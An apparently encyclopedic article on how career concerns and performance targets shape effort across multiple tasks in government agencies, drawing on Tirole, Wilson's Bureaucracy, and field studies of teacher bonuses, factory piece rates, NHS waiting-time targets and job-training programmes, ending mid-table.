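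The equal division is also unstable. When observers expect it, effort on either task improves the official's reputation equally, so the official has no reason to prefer an equal division to any other. If officials differ slightly in which task they like better, almost all of them will put all their effort into their preferred task, and observers who expected an equal division will be wrong. A small shift in expectations also upsets the equal division. If observers expect 60% of the effort to go to the first task, effort on that task improves the official's reputation more, and the official moves all effort to it.

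This instability depends on how the tasks affect each other. Suppose the official also chooses total effort, and the disutility of effort is e1²/2 + e2²/2 + γ·e1·e2, where a positive γ makes the tasks substitutes and a negative one makes them complements. If observers expect a small gap between the two efforts, near an equal division, the official's best gap is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as large. With γ = 1/2 the official triples the expected gap, and it keeps widening as observers adjust their expectations, until the official puts all effort into one task. If γ is −1/2, the gap shrinks to a third of what observers expected and, as they adjust, disappears. Complementary tasks therefore allow a lasting balance between missions even when reputation is the only reward.

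### Fuzzy missions

Observers may also not know which task an official is pursuing. In what Tirole calls a fuzzy mission equilibrium, each official concentrates on one task, but half choose the first and half the second, and observers can only guess which one an official chose from the results.

Suppose an official is equally likely to be able or mediocre and does not know which. A mediocre official succeeds at any task one time in five, regardless of effort. An able one succeeds one time in five at a neglected task, half the time at a task given half the working day, and four times in five at a task given all of it.

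If observers know the mission, they raise the chance they give that the official is able from 50% to 80% after a success and lower it to 20% after a failure. Results on the neglected task do not affect this estimate. If observers do not know the mission, they put the chance at 80% after two successes, 68% after one and 20% after none. The first success adds 48 points and the second only 12, so the official does better by concentrating on one task to secure a success there. An able official gets an average rating of 62% by concentrating and 59% by dividing the day between the two tasks.

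The fuzzy mission weakens the motive to work, even though the official still concentrates on a single task. Working all day instead of not at all raises the official's expected rating by 18 points when observers know the mission, but by only 12 when they do not. An official who fails at one task and succeeds at the other still gets a respectable rating, because observers think the success may have been at the task that counted. Tirole reports the same pattern in examples he worked out with Dewatripont, where an uncertain observer gives neither full credit for success nor full blame for failure.

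This example has no composite equilibrium, in which officials divide their effort between both tasks. If observers expected an equal division of effort, an able official would still do slightly better by concentrating on one task, so the expectation would be wrong. Tirole notes that composite missions can exist where an official shows high ability mainly by succeeding at both tasks. Whether officials balance their missions therefore depends partly on whether superiors forgive failure at one task in someone who excels at the other.

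### Why several missions weaken effort

In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole applied a multitask career-concerns model to government agencies. They found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, and that fuzzy missions make the lack of focus worse. In *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), Tirole summarises the main result as "grasp all, lose all", meaning that giving an agency more tasks typically reduces its total effort.

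Suppose the official in the example above chooses total effort e at a cost of e²/2, with δ = 0.9 and talent of mean 1 and variance 1. If observers expect the official to divide effort equally among n tasks, and the noise in each result has variance s, total effort is the square root of 0.9 − n·s. If 0.9 − n·s is zero or less, the only possible outcome is no effort.

| Number of tasks | No noise | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 |
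|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0 |

In this model, adding tasks does not weaken the career motive if performance contains no luck, but with a lot of luck, a third task eliminates it. More tasks also weaken the motive in Holmström's additive model. When talent and noise both have variance 1, a unit of effort raises perceived talent by 1/2 if observers see one result and by 1/3 if they see two, because they rely less on each.

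This result implies that an agency with too many missions may do less work on all of them. It concerns the total amount of work staff do, while Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 theorems concern how staff divide their work.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also predict, in *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), that agencies with multiple missions receive less autonomy. When several missions weaken officials' motive to work for their reputation, their superiors have more reason to prescribe procedures and demand reports. On this view, the close supervision of many public agencies is partly a response to their mandates, and giving such an agency more independence without narrowing its mandate could reduce its effort.

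Professionalisation is one of two arrangements that strengthen the motive. According to Dewatripont and colleagues, it creates a sense of mission. Tirole's account of the US Federal Trade Commission suggests how this could work: its lawyers may want to show legal skill to law firms, while its economists want to impress other economists. A profession provides observers who know what to look for, which makes one mission clear to everyone, though it may not be the mission the legislature intended.

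The second is specialisation. Tirole explains in a later article that specialists are less tempted to follow other missions, so outsiders can more easily judge them on what they were trying to do. Kaarbøe and Olsen find a related effect when two people each take one of two tasks instead of both doing both. Observers then have fewer results from which to judge each person, so they give more weight to the quality of the work that no contract can reward. This strengthens the career motive for quality.

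The models behind these results leave out much of a real career, since the official works once and is rewarded once. Dewatripont and colleagues warn that the theory is difficult to extend to more periods except in the additive model with normally distributed talent and noise, because in other models officials privately learn how productive their own effort is and must account for this. The 1999 article compares its predictions with broad patterns in the literature on bureaucracy, which is weaker evidence than measuring how officials change their behaviour when an agency gains a mission.

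### Does the most measurable goal win?

The additive model roughly supports the claim that officials neglect whatever is hard to measure. Observers give equal weight to two results with the same noise. With all variances equal to 1, a unit of effort on either task raises perceived talent by 1/3. If the noise variance of the first result falls to 1/2, a unit of effort raises perceived talent by 1/2 on the first task and only 1/4 on the second. An official who finds the tasks equally tiring and can move freely between them will then do only the first.

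More precise information can therefore distort an agent's effort and harm the principal. Nikolova (2004), in *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions*, shows this using an additive model with two tasks, and also establishes when an agent concentrates on one of them. If a park service installed accurate car counters at every gate, its superintendents might put less effort into protecting sheep, even if their pay did not depend on the count.

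The summary does not hold in Tirole's multiplicative model. If observers expect an official to put all their effort into the second task, effort on the first does nothing for the official's reputation, even if observers could measure the first task perfectly. Officials therefore work on the goal that observers watch. This may be the noisier goal, because observers' attention and officials' effort can reinforce each other.

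Noisy measurement still limits which tasks can become the mission. In the example with δ = 0.9, an official with a single mission exerts effort equal to the square root of 0.9 − s, where s is the task's noise variance, so effort falls to zero when s reaches 0.9. Any task below that limit can become the mission, though a noisier one motivates less effort. Neither model gives officials an incentive to pursue a goal whose results outsiders cannot observe.

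The value of a task to the public does not affect the official's choice in these examples. Observers want to know how able the official is, and a useless task can reveal that as well as a useful one. Tirole compares officials to students who can study mathematics, Latin or both. Even if the subjects are equally difficult and desirable, students neglect Latin when universities select on mathematics grades, and Latin grades then reveal less about them.

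To explain why observers watch one goal and not another, Tirole borrows Thomas Schelling's idea that apparently irrelevant facts can help people settle on the same expectation. A constitution, a law or a charismatic leader can make everybody expect a particular mission by announcing it. Immediate rewards can do the same, since a small benefit such as fewer hostile hearings may tip officials and observers towards one goal. Measurability could matter too, because a committee can more easily ask about a published figure than about the state of a habitat. That is a plausible reason why officials and observers would often settle on easily measured goals, but it depends on how committees behave, and the theorems do not establish it.

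Career concerns can also push officials towards a goal that is harder to measure, if politicians favour it. In 2023 Tirole discussed proposals to make central banks help fight climate change as well as control inflation. Statisticians publish inflation figures regularly, whereas a central bank may lack the staff to verify companies' claims about emissions and a method for deciding which investments are green. He nevertheless warned of "mission substitution", in which an agency takes resources from its core mission to serve a new one. He thought this especially likely if the agency's budget does not grow and the new mission ranks high with politicians who influence its leaders' careers. His warning is a forecast from theory.

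Officials concerned about their careers may resist new missions. Those who know they are able may want a clear mission that lets them prove it, and less able colleagues may then have to go along to hide their lower ability. Officials who do not know how well they would do at a task have more reason to refuse it. Tirole conjectures that this is why some agencies turn down new work, and mentions fear of more oversight, clashes of culture and competition for resources as other possible explanations.

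Even when observers watch the right goal, more detailed information about it does not always increase effort. Dewatripont and colleagues discuss schools that report only whether a student passed. Employers learn less from this than from an exact grade, but a student near the pass mark may work harder because a small improvement can turn a fail into a pass.

### Combining bonuses with career motives

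Many employees care about both their bonus and their reputation. Kaarbøe and Olsen give the example of a hospital doctor who can treat more patients or spend more time on each. The hospital can write the number of patients into a contract. Quality is too complicated to specify in a contract, but colleagues and other hospitals learn about it through professional networks, so it affects the doctor's career.

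Let c1 be the career incentive to treat more patients and c2 the career incentive to treat them well. A unit of effort is worth f to the hospital if it goes into numbers and g if it goes into quality, and γ again measures how strongly the tasks compete. If the hospital wants both kinds of work, its best bonus for numbers is

f − c1 + γ·(c2 − g).

A career incentive to treat more patients replaces part of the bonus, but a career incentive for quality allows a larger bonus, because it protects quality when the hospital pays more for patient numbers. Suppose f and g are both 1, γ is 1/2 and both career incentives are 0.5. The best bonus is then 0.25. If the career incentive for quality rose to 0.7, the best bonus would rise to 0.35.

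If the career incentive for quality is weak, the hospital may do better to give up on quality. In this example, once that incentive falls below about 0.42, the best contract pays for quantity as if quality did not matter, and the doctor does no work on quality. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who took some care unpaid, Kaarbøe and Olsen's doctor works on quality only for his reputation, so when that motive is too weak, holding back the bonus for quantity protects very little quality.

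The formula also reverses the standard result that a noisier measure calls for a weaker reward. That result holds in the 1991 model because the agent dislikes risk, but the doctor in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model does not mind risk. When the patient count becomes noisier, observers rely less on it and more on quality in judging the doctor. If this shifts the career incentives from 0.5 each to 0.4 for numbers and 0.6 for quality, the best bonus rises from 0.25 to 0.4, because the hospital has to pay more for numbers to restore the balance.

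Reputational incentives can be too strong as well as too weak. When the career incentive for quality exceeds the value of quality to the hospital, strengthening it further reduces the combined welfare of hospital and doctor. A surgeon might spend hours on refinements that impress other surgeons but do little for patients. The hospital should then raise the bonus for quantity to shift some of that effort back.

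Concern for reputation and promotion affects when in a career bonuses should be strongest. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy concluded in 1992 that bonuses should grow as retirement approaches, to make up for the fading career motive. They assumed that the employer could reward everything it cared about through one overall measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen find that without such a measure, it may be best to make bonuses strongest early on, when professionals are most tempted to put too much effort into whatever builds a reputation.

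Kaarbøe and Olsen also examine a result from the 1999 article on government agencies, under which an agency should run on a fixed budget with no performance pay. They list four assumptions behind it:

- the principal cares about total effort and not about its division;
- a contract can reward only one task;
- the tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent;
- career incentives are positive and equal on all the tasks that no contract can reward.

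Their own formula gives a similar answer when the tasks are equally valuable, the career incentives are equal and γ is close to 1. The best bonus that keeps both tasks going is then close to zero. They consider these assumptions strong and conclude that an employer can typically pay for one task without causing staff to abandon the others. When γ is 1/2, as in the doctor's case, staff can receive some performance pay and still do both kinds of work.

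## What did James Q. Wilson find inside government agencies?

In the career-concerns models, an agency can settle on any of several missions, but the models do not predict which one its staff will adopt. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard and later at the University of California, Los Angeles, explored that question in *Bureaucracy* (Wilson, 1989), using case studies of armies, prisons, schools, diplomats, postal workers and regulators, most of them American. He concluded that each agency builds a culture around its critical tasks, and that the goals in its statute often explain little of what its staff do.

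### What shapes the working day

Wilson divided an agency's staff into three groups that face different pressures. Operators do the agency's basic work, managers stand between the operators and the political world, and executives seek money and political support. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) uses this division to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Staff at a contractor warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, but a NASA manager frustrated by delays rejected the warning, and the executives who ordered the launch never heard it.

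A statute can shape operators' work if it sets an operational goal, one clear enough that people can tell whether the agency has reached it. Tirole cites Wilson's finding that the Social Security Administration, which pays old-age pensions, did well with the goal of paying benefits on time and accurately. Many statutes set no such goal, and operators then get their tasks from other sources.

Wilson found that agency workers often take their priorities from the situation in front of them. A prison may exist to rehabilitate or to deter, but a correctional officer spends each shift among inmates and puts most effort into controlling them. Training also shapes priorities, as it does for the Federal Trade Commission's lawyers and economists. Colleagues matter too, since a soldier in combat depends on the few people nearby, and their expectations can influence the soldier more than the aims of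 the war.

Wilson thought officials' political beliefs made less difference. William Niskanen, an economist whose theory of bureaucracy Wilson had criticised, disputed this in Reason's *Getting Down to Details*. People choose which agency to join and whether to stay, so observing those who remain cannot show that beliefs have no effect.

### Four kinds of agency

Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe outputs, by which he meant operators' daily work, and whether they can observe outcomes. The examples below come from *Bureaucracy*.

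| Type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the result? | Example | Expected problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Internal Revenue Service | Staff favour results that managers can count |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Armed forces in peacetime | Following procedure becomes the aim |
| Craft | No | Yes | Criminal investigators | Abuses happen out of sight |
| Coping | No | No | Schools | Managers have little to go on except complaints |

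Wilson thus thought that work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them, which is a version of the popular claim. His account of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which he classed as procedural, describes a nearly pure multitask problem. Its inspectors must look for both accident risks and health hazards. As the policy consultant davekasten notes in a review of the book, they concentrated on clear-cut safety violations, which were easy to write up but had minor consequences. Health hazards were more serious and harder to measure.

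In craft agencies, Wilson looked to professional standards and a sense of mission to prevent abuses that managers could not see. He did not think closer measurement would suit every type of agency. *Building Resilience in Public Organizations* (Van de Walle, 2014) explains that only a few agencies are production agencies, but Wilson saw reformers imposing tight procedures and detailed records on every agency.

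Gregory (2000), in *Getting better but feeling worse*, made a similar complaint about New Zealand. A law there separated outputs from outcomes, and Gregory thought this encouraged officials to concentrate on outputs because they are generally easier to measure. He doubted that a production model suited social or probation work. He argued from incentives and gave no specific examples of neglected work. He also expected able officials to find ways around requirements they considered irrelevant.

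### Duties that surround the main task

Agencies also have what Wilson called contextual goals, which are duties that limit how they may pursue their main task. A police department exists to prevent crime and catch criminals, but it must protect the rights of the people it arrests. Contextual goals also include the duties Congress places on every federal agency, such as answering requests for information.

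Outsiders can enforce many of these duties by complaining or going to court. They can usually point to a breach at once, whereas success at the main task may take years to show. Managers therefore have reason to be cautious, and Wilson linked contextual goals to risk aversion. *Unraveling Red Tape*, a review of the book, agrees that many agencies define good work mainly as staying within constraints. It warns that Wilson, who wanted to deregulate government, overlooked how persistent such ideas are.

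Conspicuous failures can keep an agency from neglecting safety, even when nobody can measure success. The patients a careful drug regulator has saved are hard to count, but a harmful drug makes headlines. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* recalls Wilson's observation that the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to approve drugs that might cause a scandal.

Agencies can neglect even easily measured goals. In a chapter reprinted as *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson described the Registry of Motor Vehicles in Watertown, Massachusetts, where twenty-five people were often queuing when the office opened. Anyone could count the people waiting, but the manager could not hire or dismiss clerks at will, and no legislator stood to gain from spending more on the office. If service improved, people would come to Watertown instead of Boston and the queue would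 grow again. Wilson concluded that business managers attend to the "bottom line" of profit, while government managers attend to the "top line" of constraints.

### The price of a mission

Wilson uses "mission" to mean a purpose that an agency's staff share and value. A mission lets the head of an agency trust operators to act as the head would. It also reduces the need for scarce rewards, because people want to do the work.

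The drawback is that staff give "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside the mission. Wilson wrote that State Department diplomats have little interest in embassy security. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates electricity, power engineers think harder about efficient generating units than about conservation or environmental protection. Air Force fighter pilots look down on air transport.

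The power engineers fit the claim that the measurable goal takes priority, since the cost of electricity is easier to measure than the health of a river. The diplomats and pilots don't fit it, because they preferred the task that was harder to measure. An inspector can check an embassy's walls and locks more easily than anyone can tell whether diplomacy has made the country safer. In peacetime, the Air Force can count the cargo it carries but can't observe whether its fighters would win a war. Wilson chose these cases as illustrations, so they show that a mission can outweigh measurability but not how often it does.

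Prasad and Tomaino (2014), in *Heterogeneity in Organizations*, identify another possible drawback of a shared mission. In their model, two employees each develop a project, and the agency may have money for only one. If both care about the same mission, each benefits from the other's success and is tempted to leave the work to the other. Employees with different missions compete for the money, which gives them another reason to work.

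Suppose an employee gains 1 from a funded project that fits their own mission and 0.6 from one that fits a colleague's. An effort of e gives the employee's project a probability e of success and reduces the employee's gain by e². If both employees' projects succeed, a coin toss decides which one gets the money. Each employee then chooses an effort of 0.33 if they share a mission and 0.36 if they do not. The agency head has to weigh this extra effort against projects that stray from what the head wants. On this account, the Park Service's internal arguments over conservation and recreation may have some value.

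### Why agencies refuse new work

Wilson collected cases in which officials did not welcome new tasks, though they would have if they mainly wanted larger budgets. davekasten recounts several of them. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, although it made up two thirds of the department's budget. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not want money for narcotics work, because its agents could not solve drug trafficking as they could solve a kidnapping. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less supervision by the Pentagon.

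Wilson's explanation was that officials value their agency's culture and autonomy, and a task that does not fit threatens both. The Social Security Administration, for example, could not refuse to take on disability insurance. Its staff had been proud of getting pensions out and had welcomed longer opening hours to serve pensioners better. Now they had to decide which applicants were truly disabled. The agency missed deadlines, morale collapsed and conflict with Congress followed.

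Difficulty in measuring results may explain part of this resistance. Staff can verify a person's age from a document, but assessing disability requires judgement, and the FBI lacked a clear way to show success against drugs. This difficulty does not explain the Department of Agriculture's attitude, since officials can easily count food stamps.

### Measuring police work

Police work and its results are among the hardest for agency managers to observe, but Wilson thought such work could still be judged. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) argued that the search for better measures would fail as long as it relied on figures for a whole city or precinct. The police have only a partial effect on a city's crime rate, so they do not necessarily deserve blame or credit when it changes. Response times and arrest rates describe what officers do and may have no relation to public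 order.

Wilson proposed that police departments instead try to make particular neighbourhoods safer and more orderly, and assess each one before and after they act. They would first judge how serious the disorder was and whether they could realistically reduce it, then identify a specific problem, such as a bar with frequent brawls or a landlord who let drug dealers use a building. To check the results, a department could track calls from one address, pay a resident to count panhandlers and suspected dealers at set times, and survey residents by telephone. These figures might improve even while the city's crime rate got worse.

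One objection is that crime may just move to the next neighbourhood. Wilson replied that the available evidence on burglary, robbery and drug dealing suggested that usually much less than all of it moves. He was less hopeful that police departments would adopt the approach, because he expected only a minority of chiefs to want to work this way.

Wilson's measures also leave out fair play and civil behaviour. He confined his argument to safe and orderly streets, and remarked in a note that adding these goals would complicate the argument but not change it. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, adding them could change it. If a captain's promotion depended on the number of panhandlers, officers might improve the figure by driving panhandlers away unfairly. The measures are therefore safer as a guide for adjusting police deployments and tactics, which was Wilson's stated purpose, than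 as a basis for rewards.

### Wilson and the economists

Wilson and the economists agree that staff may pursue one goal and neglect others, but they explain it differently. In the career models, officials follow the goal that observers watch. Wilson thought officials also respond to their workload, their colleagues, their profession and their own convictions. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* tells how Wilson's former student John DiIulio asked him why he applied rational choice theory to criminals but not to officials. Wilson answered that the theory explained why most career criminals break laws, but not why most public servants try to carry them out faithfully.

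The two approaches are easier to combine than this exchange suggests. The multitask model allows for staff who enjoy a task, and Dewatripont and colleagues treat professionalisation as a source of mission. *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, by Besley and Persson, models culture and organisational design as developing together. In their model, organisations with the same technology and market conditions can settle into different cultures.

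The disagreement matters most when a principal starts to measure a neglected task. If a committee publishes embassy security ratings and rewards improvement, diplomats should change their behaviour if they ignored security only because nobody asked about it, but may change little if they regard it as someone else's job. In Wilson's view, culture and profession can keep an agency from meeting a goal, whether the goal is measured or vague. His cases do not show how large a reward would be needed to overcome them.

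### How far the cases go

Wilson called *Bureaucracy* "not very theoretical", and he doubted that a worthwhile theory of organisations would ever exist. Niskanen complained that Wilson offered almost as many explanations as facts, and argued that his categories are useful only if people can tell beforehand which one an agency belongs to. The book's subject index illustrates the difficulty by listing the Social Security Administration as both a production agency and a procedural agency, with the same page number for each.

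Wilson's evidence was mostly American, which limits some of his conclusions. He blamed the separation of powers for much of the inefficiency he described, but Niskanen objected that Wilson had no evidence that agencies under parliamentary or authoritarian governments were more efficient. Some of his favourable examples also became less convincing. As davekasten points out, Wilson praised the Defense Department, the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, whose reputations for effectiveness changed greatly in the following decade.

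Statistical evidence on Wilson's typology is limited. *Measuring organization* (2013) used statistical models of air quality to compare three ways of classifying US state environmental agencies. His had some advantages over the most commonly used classification, which may have been the weakest of the three. This suggests that his types capture real differences between agencies, but the study did not test whether a strong mission leads staff to neglect other tasks.

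In *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, Carpenter (2020) defends Wilson's method but criticises how others have used it. Wilson took care to state the conditions under which he compared agencies, but his successors have often been less careful. Carpenter suggests that some comparisons between agencies, including numerical ones, may be literally nonsensical.

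## Does effort really shift when schools, hospitals and offices are judged on one task?

Readers cannot tell from Wilson's account of workplace safety inspectors what the inspectors would have done under different incentives. To find that out, researchers must compare similar staff with and without a reward for one task, and record how both groups handle another task that earns nothing. They have done this in schools, factories, hospitals and job-placement services.

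When staff are rewarded for improving a figure, it can improve because they shift effort from other tasks, game the figure, or work harder overall. These responses can occur together, as when the superintendent worked harder overall but did less for wildlife. If performance on an unrewarded task stays the same, the reward had a narrow effect but did not crowd out that task.

### Schools in Kenya and India

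In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, drawn at random from 100 that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, compared these schools with the other 50. Teachers won prizes if their school's pupils did best, or improved most, on the district exams. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. A pupil who missed the exams was counted as having a very low score, to discourage dropping out.

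By the second year, the score that determined the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. A rise of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. Most of the rise came from more pupils sitting the exams rather than from learning. Pupils who sat the exams averaged 38 points out of 100, while an absent pupil counted as about 13. The share of pupils sitting the exams rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 1.8 points to the average. Better marks among those who sat the exams added about 1 point. The dropout rate did not fall, so the extra candidates were pupils who would have stayed enrolled anyway.

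Glewwe and colleagues also looked at work that earned no prize. On a separate exam set by the charity, pupils in the prize schools did no better than others. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time with or without prizes. Pupils reported no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions, where guessing helps, than on fill-in-the-blank questions. In the year after the prizes ended, the gain in the score used to award them disappeared.

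These results show a narrow response but not crowding out. Teachers added preparation sessions and got more pupils to the exam, while their broader teaching seems to have stayed the same. Glewwe and colleagues saw no negative effects of the kind they would expect if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes.

In an Indian experiment, pupils improved even in subjects that did not count towards their teachers' bonuses. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh from 2005 to 2007. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's own results, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results and 100 to no bonus. The bonuses depended on pupils' average improvement in maths and language. Pupils in the higher grades also took tests in science and social studies, and by the second year teachers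 knew that these would not affect their pay.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without rewards | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
| Size of reward | Prizes worth 21–43% of a month's salary, for 24 of the 50 schools | Bonuses averaging about 3% of annual salary |
| Rewarded exams, year 2 | +0.14 | +0.27 in maths, +0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded exams, year 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
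| Teachers' attendance | No clear change | No clear change |

Exam effects are in standard deviations.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman traced the gains in science and social studies to improvement in maths and especially language. After they accounted for each pupil's progress in maths and language, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference. In second-year science the remaining difference was −0.05, on the edge of statistical significance, so teachers may have neglected science a little. But pupils who read better still learned more science, which means the rewarded teaching produced part of the unrewarded gains. This differs from complementarity in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, because teaching language did not necessarily make teaching science less tiring.

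Exam technique probably accounts for only part of the gain. Glewwe and colleagues noted that some of the Indian questions were multiple-choice, so skills from preparation sessions might have carried over to other subjects. But when Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared question types in maths and language, the gains on written answers were statistically indistinguishable from those on multiple-choice questions in five of six comparisons. Pupils also improved on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form.

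The two trials differed in too many ways to say why India did better, but individual bonuses may be one reason. After two years in India, scores had risen by 0.28 standard deviations where teachers earned bonuses for their own pupils' results and by 0.15 where the teachers in a school shared one, as in Kenya.

Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on learning. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate that a Kentucky scheme raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but raised scores on another test by much less.

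### Quantity against quality in factories

A field experiment in Chinese factories came closer to the situation in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, offered workers a bonus for quantity and also recorded quality, which earned no bonus. They had more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers.

Workers whose basic pay was a flat wage produced much more under the bonus, but quality fell sharply. The bonus raised output only slightly among workers whose basic pay already depended on quantity, and their quality didn't change. The workers on a flat wage had probably been taking care without being paid for it, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, and the bonus gave them a reason to stop. Workers on piece rates already had that incentive, so the bonus changed little.

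### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health put English hospitals under unusually strong pressure by publishing star ratings of National Health Service (NHS) organisations, based heavily on a few key targets. Managers who missed the targets risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this a regime of "targets and terror".

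Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The figures were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

Bevan and Hood doubted that all of this was real. According to official figures, hospitals dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported such a short stay. Inspectors found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until emergency department staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding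 patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Bevan and Hood count all of these as gaming, along with reduced performance where no target applied. A false response time does not necessarily take effort from other patients, but two of their examples do involve shifting effort. Doctors reported that hospitals cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring emergency waits. At one major hospital, managers met the target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reports linked these delays to 25 patients losing their sight over two years, which is probably an underestimate.

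Statistical studies of many hospitals found much less harm. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) examined the four-hour emergency target between 2003 and 2006 in all 155 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. They looked separately for gaming and for reduced effort on unmeasured aspects of performance. They found that waits fell dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted.

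In *Effort as Investment*, Friedman and Kelman (2007) studied short-term rewards that the government offered British hospitals. Performance rose during the rewarded periods, but also before and after them. Hospitals that had only shifted effort to collect a reward would have had little reason to improve outside those periods. Friedman and Kelman explain the pattern as investment, in which staff prepare for the reward by learning new skills or reorganising their work, and the improvement outlasts the reward. They found little sign that effort fell on other aspects of care.

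Planned treatment offers a better comparison, because Scotland did not adopt England's strict, published waiting-time targets. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared changes in the two countries and found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by considerably more. English hospitals treated more planned patients with no apparent reduction in emergency care, and some measures of quality improved. Hospitals did manipulate the lists by suspending or removing patients, whose waiting time then did not count. This did not harm patients' health on the measures of quality that Propper and colleagues examined.

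The emergency target applied to every English hospital, so researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) instead estimated how waits would have been distributed without the four-hour deadline, and how the patients whom hospitals hurried through would then have fared. Their data covered 15 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and showed a large spike in departures around the four-hour mark, according to NBER's summary of the research, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

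They concluded that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14% within 30 days and by 3% within a year. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. Although outcomes improved, many of these admissions seem to have been gaming, made mainly to end the recorded wait, since the patients used few further resources. Government payments for inpatient care still rose by about 5%.

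Gruber and colleagues also asked whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved the lives, and the evidence points to shorter waits. The effect on deaths varied with the severity of patients' conditions, which affected how much the target shortened their waits, but not with crowding on the wards, which affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. The method assumes that doctors did not select particular kinds of patient to hurry through, and the patients' recorded characteristics support this.

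Bevan and Hood's cases and the more favourable averages can both be right. The eye clinic was one service at one hospital, and it met a target for outpatient appointments, so a national study of emergency departments would not have detected the lost follow-up appointments.

### Job training and civil servants

Public offices provide evidence that gaming can itself use up productive effort. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied US job-training agencies that earned awards for good results between 1987 and 1989. Staff reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. The study tested whether this only affected the records or also diverted resources, such as staff time, from training. It found that the gaming damaged the agencies' true goal.

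Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed studies of training schemes for disadvantaged people. Most of the evidence suggested that performance systems did not increase the average participant's gains. They did lead staff to behave strategically and to "cream skim", or choose applicants who were likely to do well anyway, which can raise an agency's placement rate without helping anyone more than before.

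Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement providers that moved from contracts paying partly for results to contracts paying only for results. Because the change was gradual, they could compare providers at different stages. Providers gamed the system and selected easier clients, though this had little effect on outcomes. Paying only for results helped more of the easier-to-employ people find jobs, but it did not improve one aspect of job quality, how long the jobs lasted.

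Evidence from Nigeria concerns management in general. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined a survey of management practices in the civil service with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the paper, a substantial increase in incentives and monitoring (one standard deviation) was associated with a 14% lower completion rate. That version attributes the shortfall partly to poorly targeted incentives for officials with several tasks, and partly to subjective appraisals that leave room for dysfunctional responses.

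In Nigeria, projects did worse where monitoring was closer, even though an engineer can check whether a borehole or a clinic is finished. This does not fit the idea that effort goes to the measurable goal. Perhaps superiors rewarded something else, such as orderly paperwork. Causation may also run the other way, if senior officials watch troubled organisations more closely. Rasul et al. (2017), who tested whether the pattern also held in Ghana's civil service, describe the Nigerian results as partial correlations, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the school trials.

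### When rewards did harm

As with Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, a reward can crowd out only effort that staff already give. Muralidharan and Sundararaman apply this point to a teacher who divides time between good teaching and drilling for the test. Suppose an hour of good teaching produces 1 unit of learning and an hour of drill produces half a unit, but drill raises test scores more. If a bonus leads the teacher to work six hours, all on drill, pupils gain 3 units, as much as they would from three hours of good teaching.

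| Hours of good teaching without a bonus | Learning without a bonus | Learning with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
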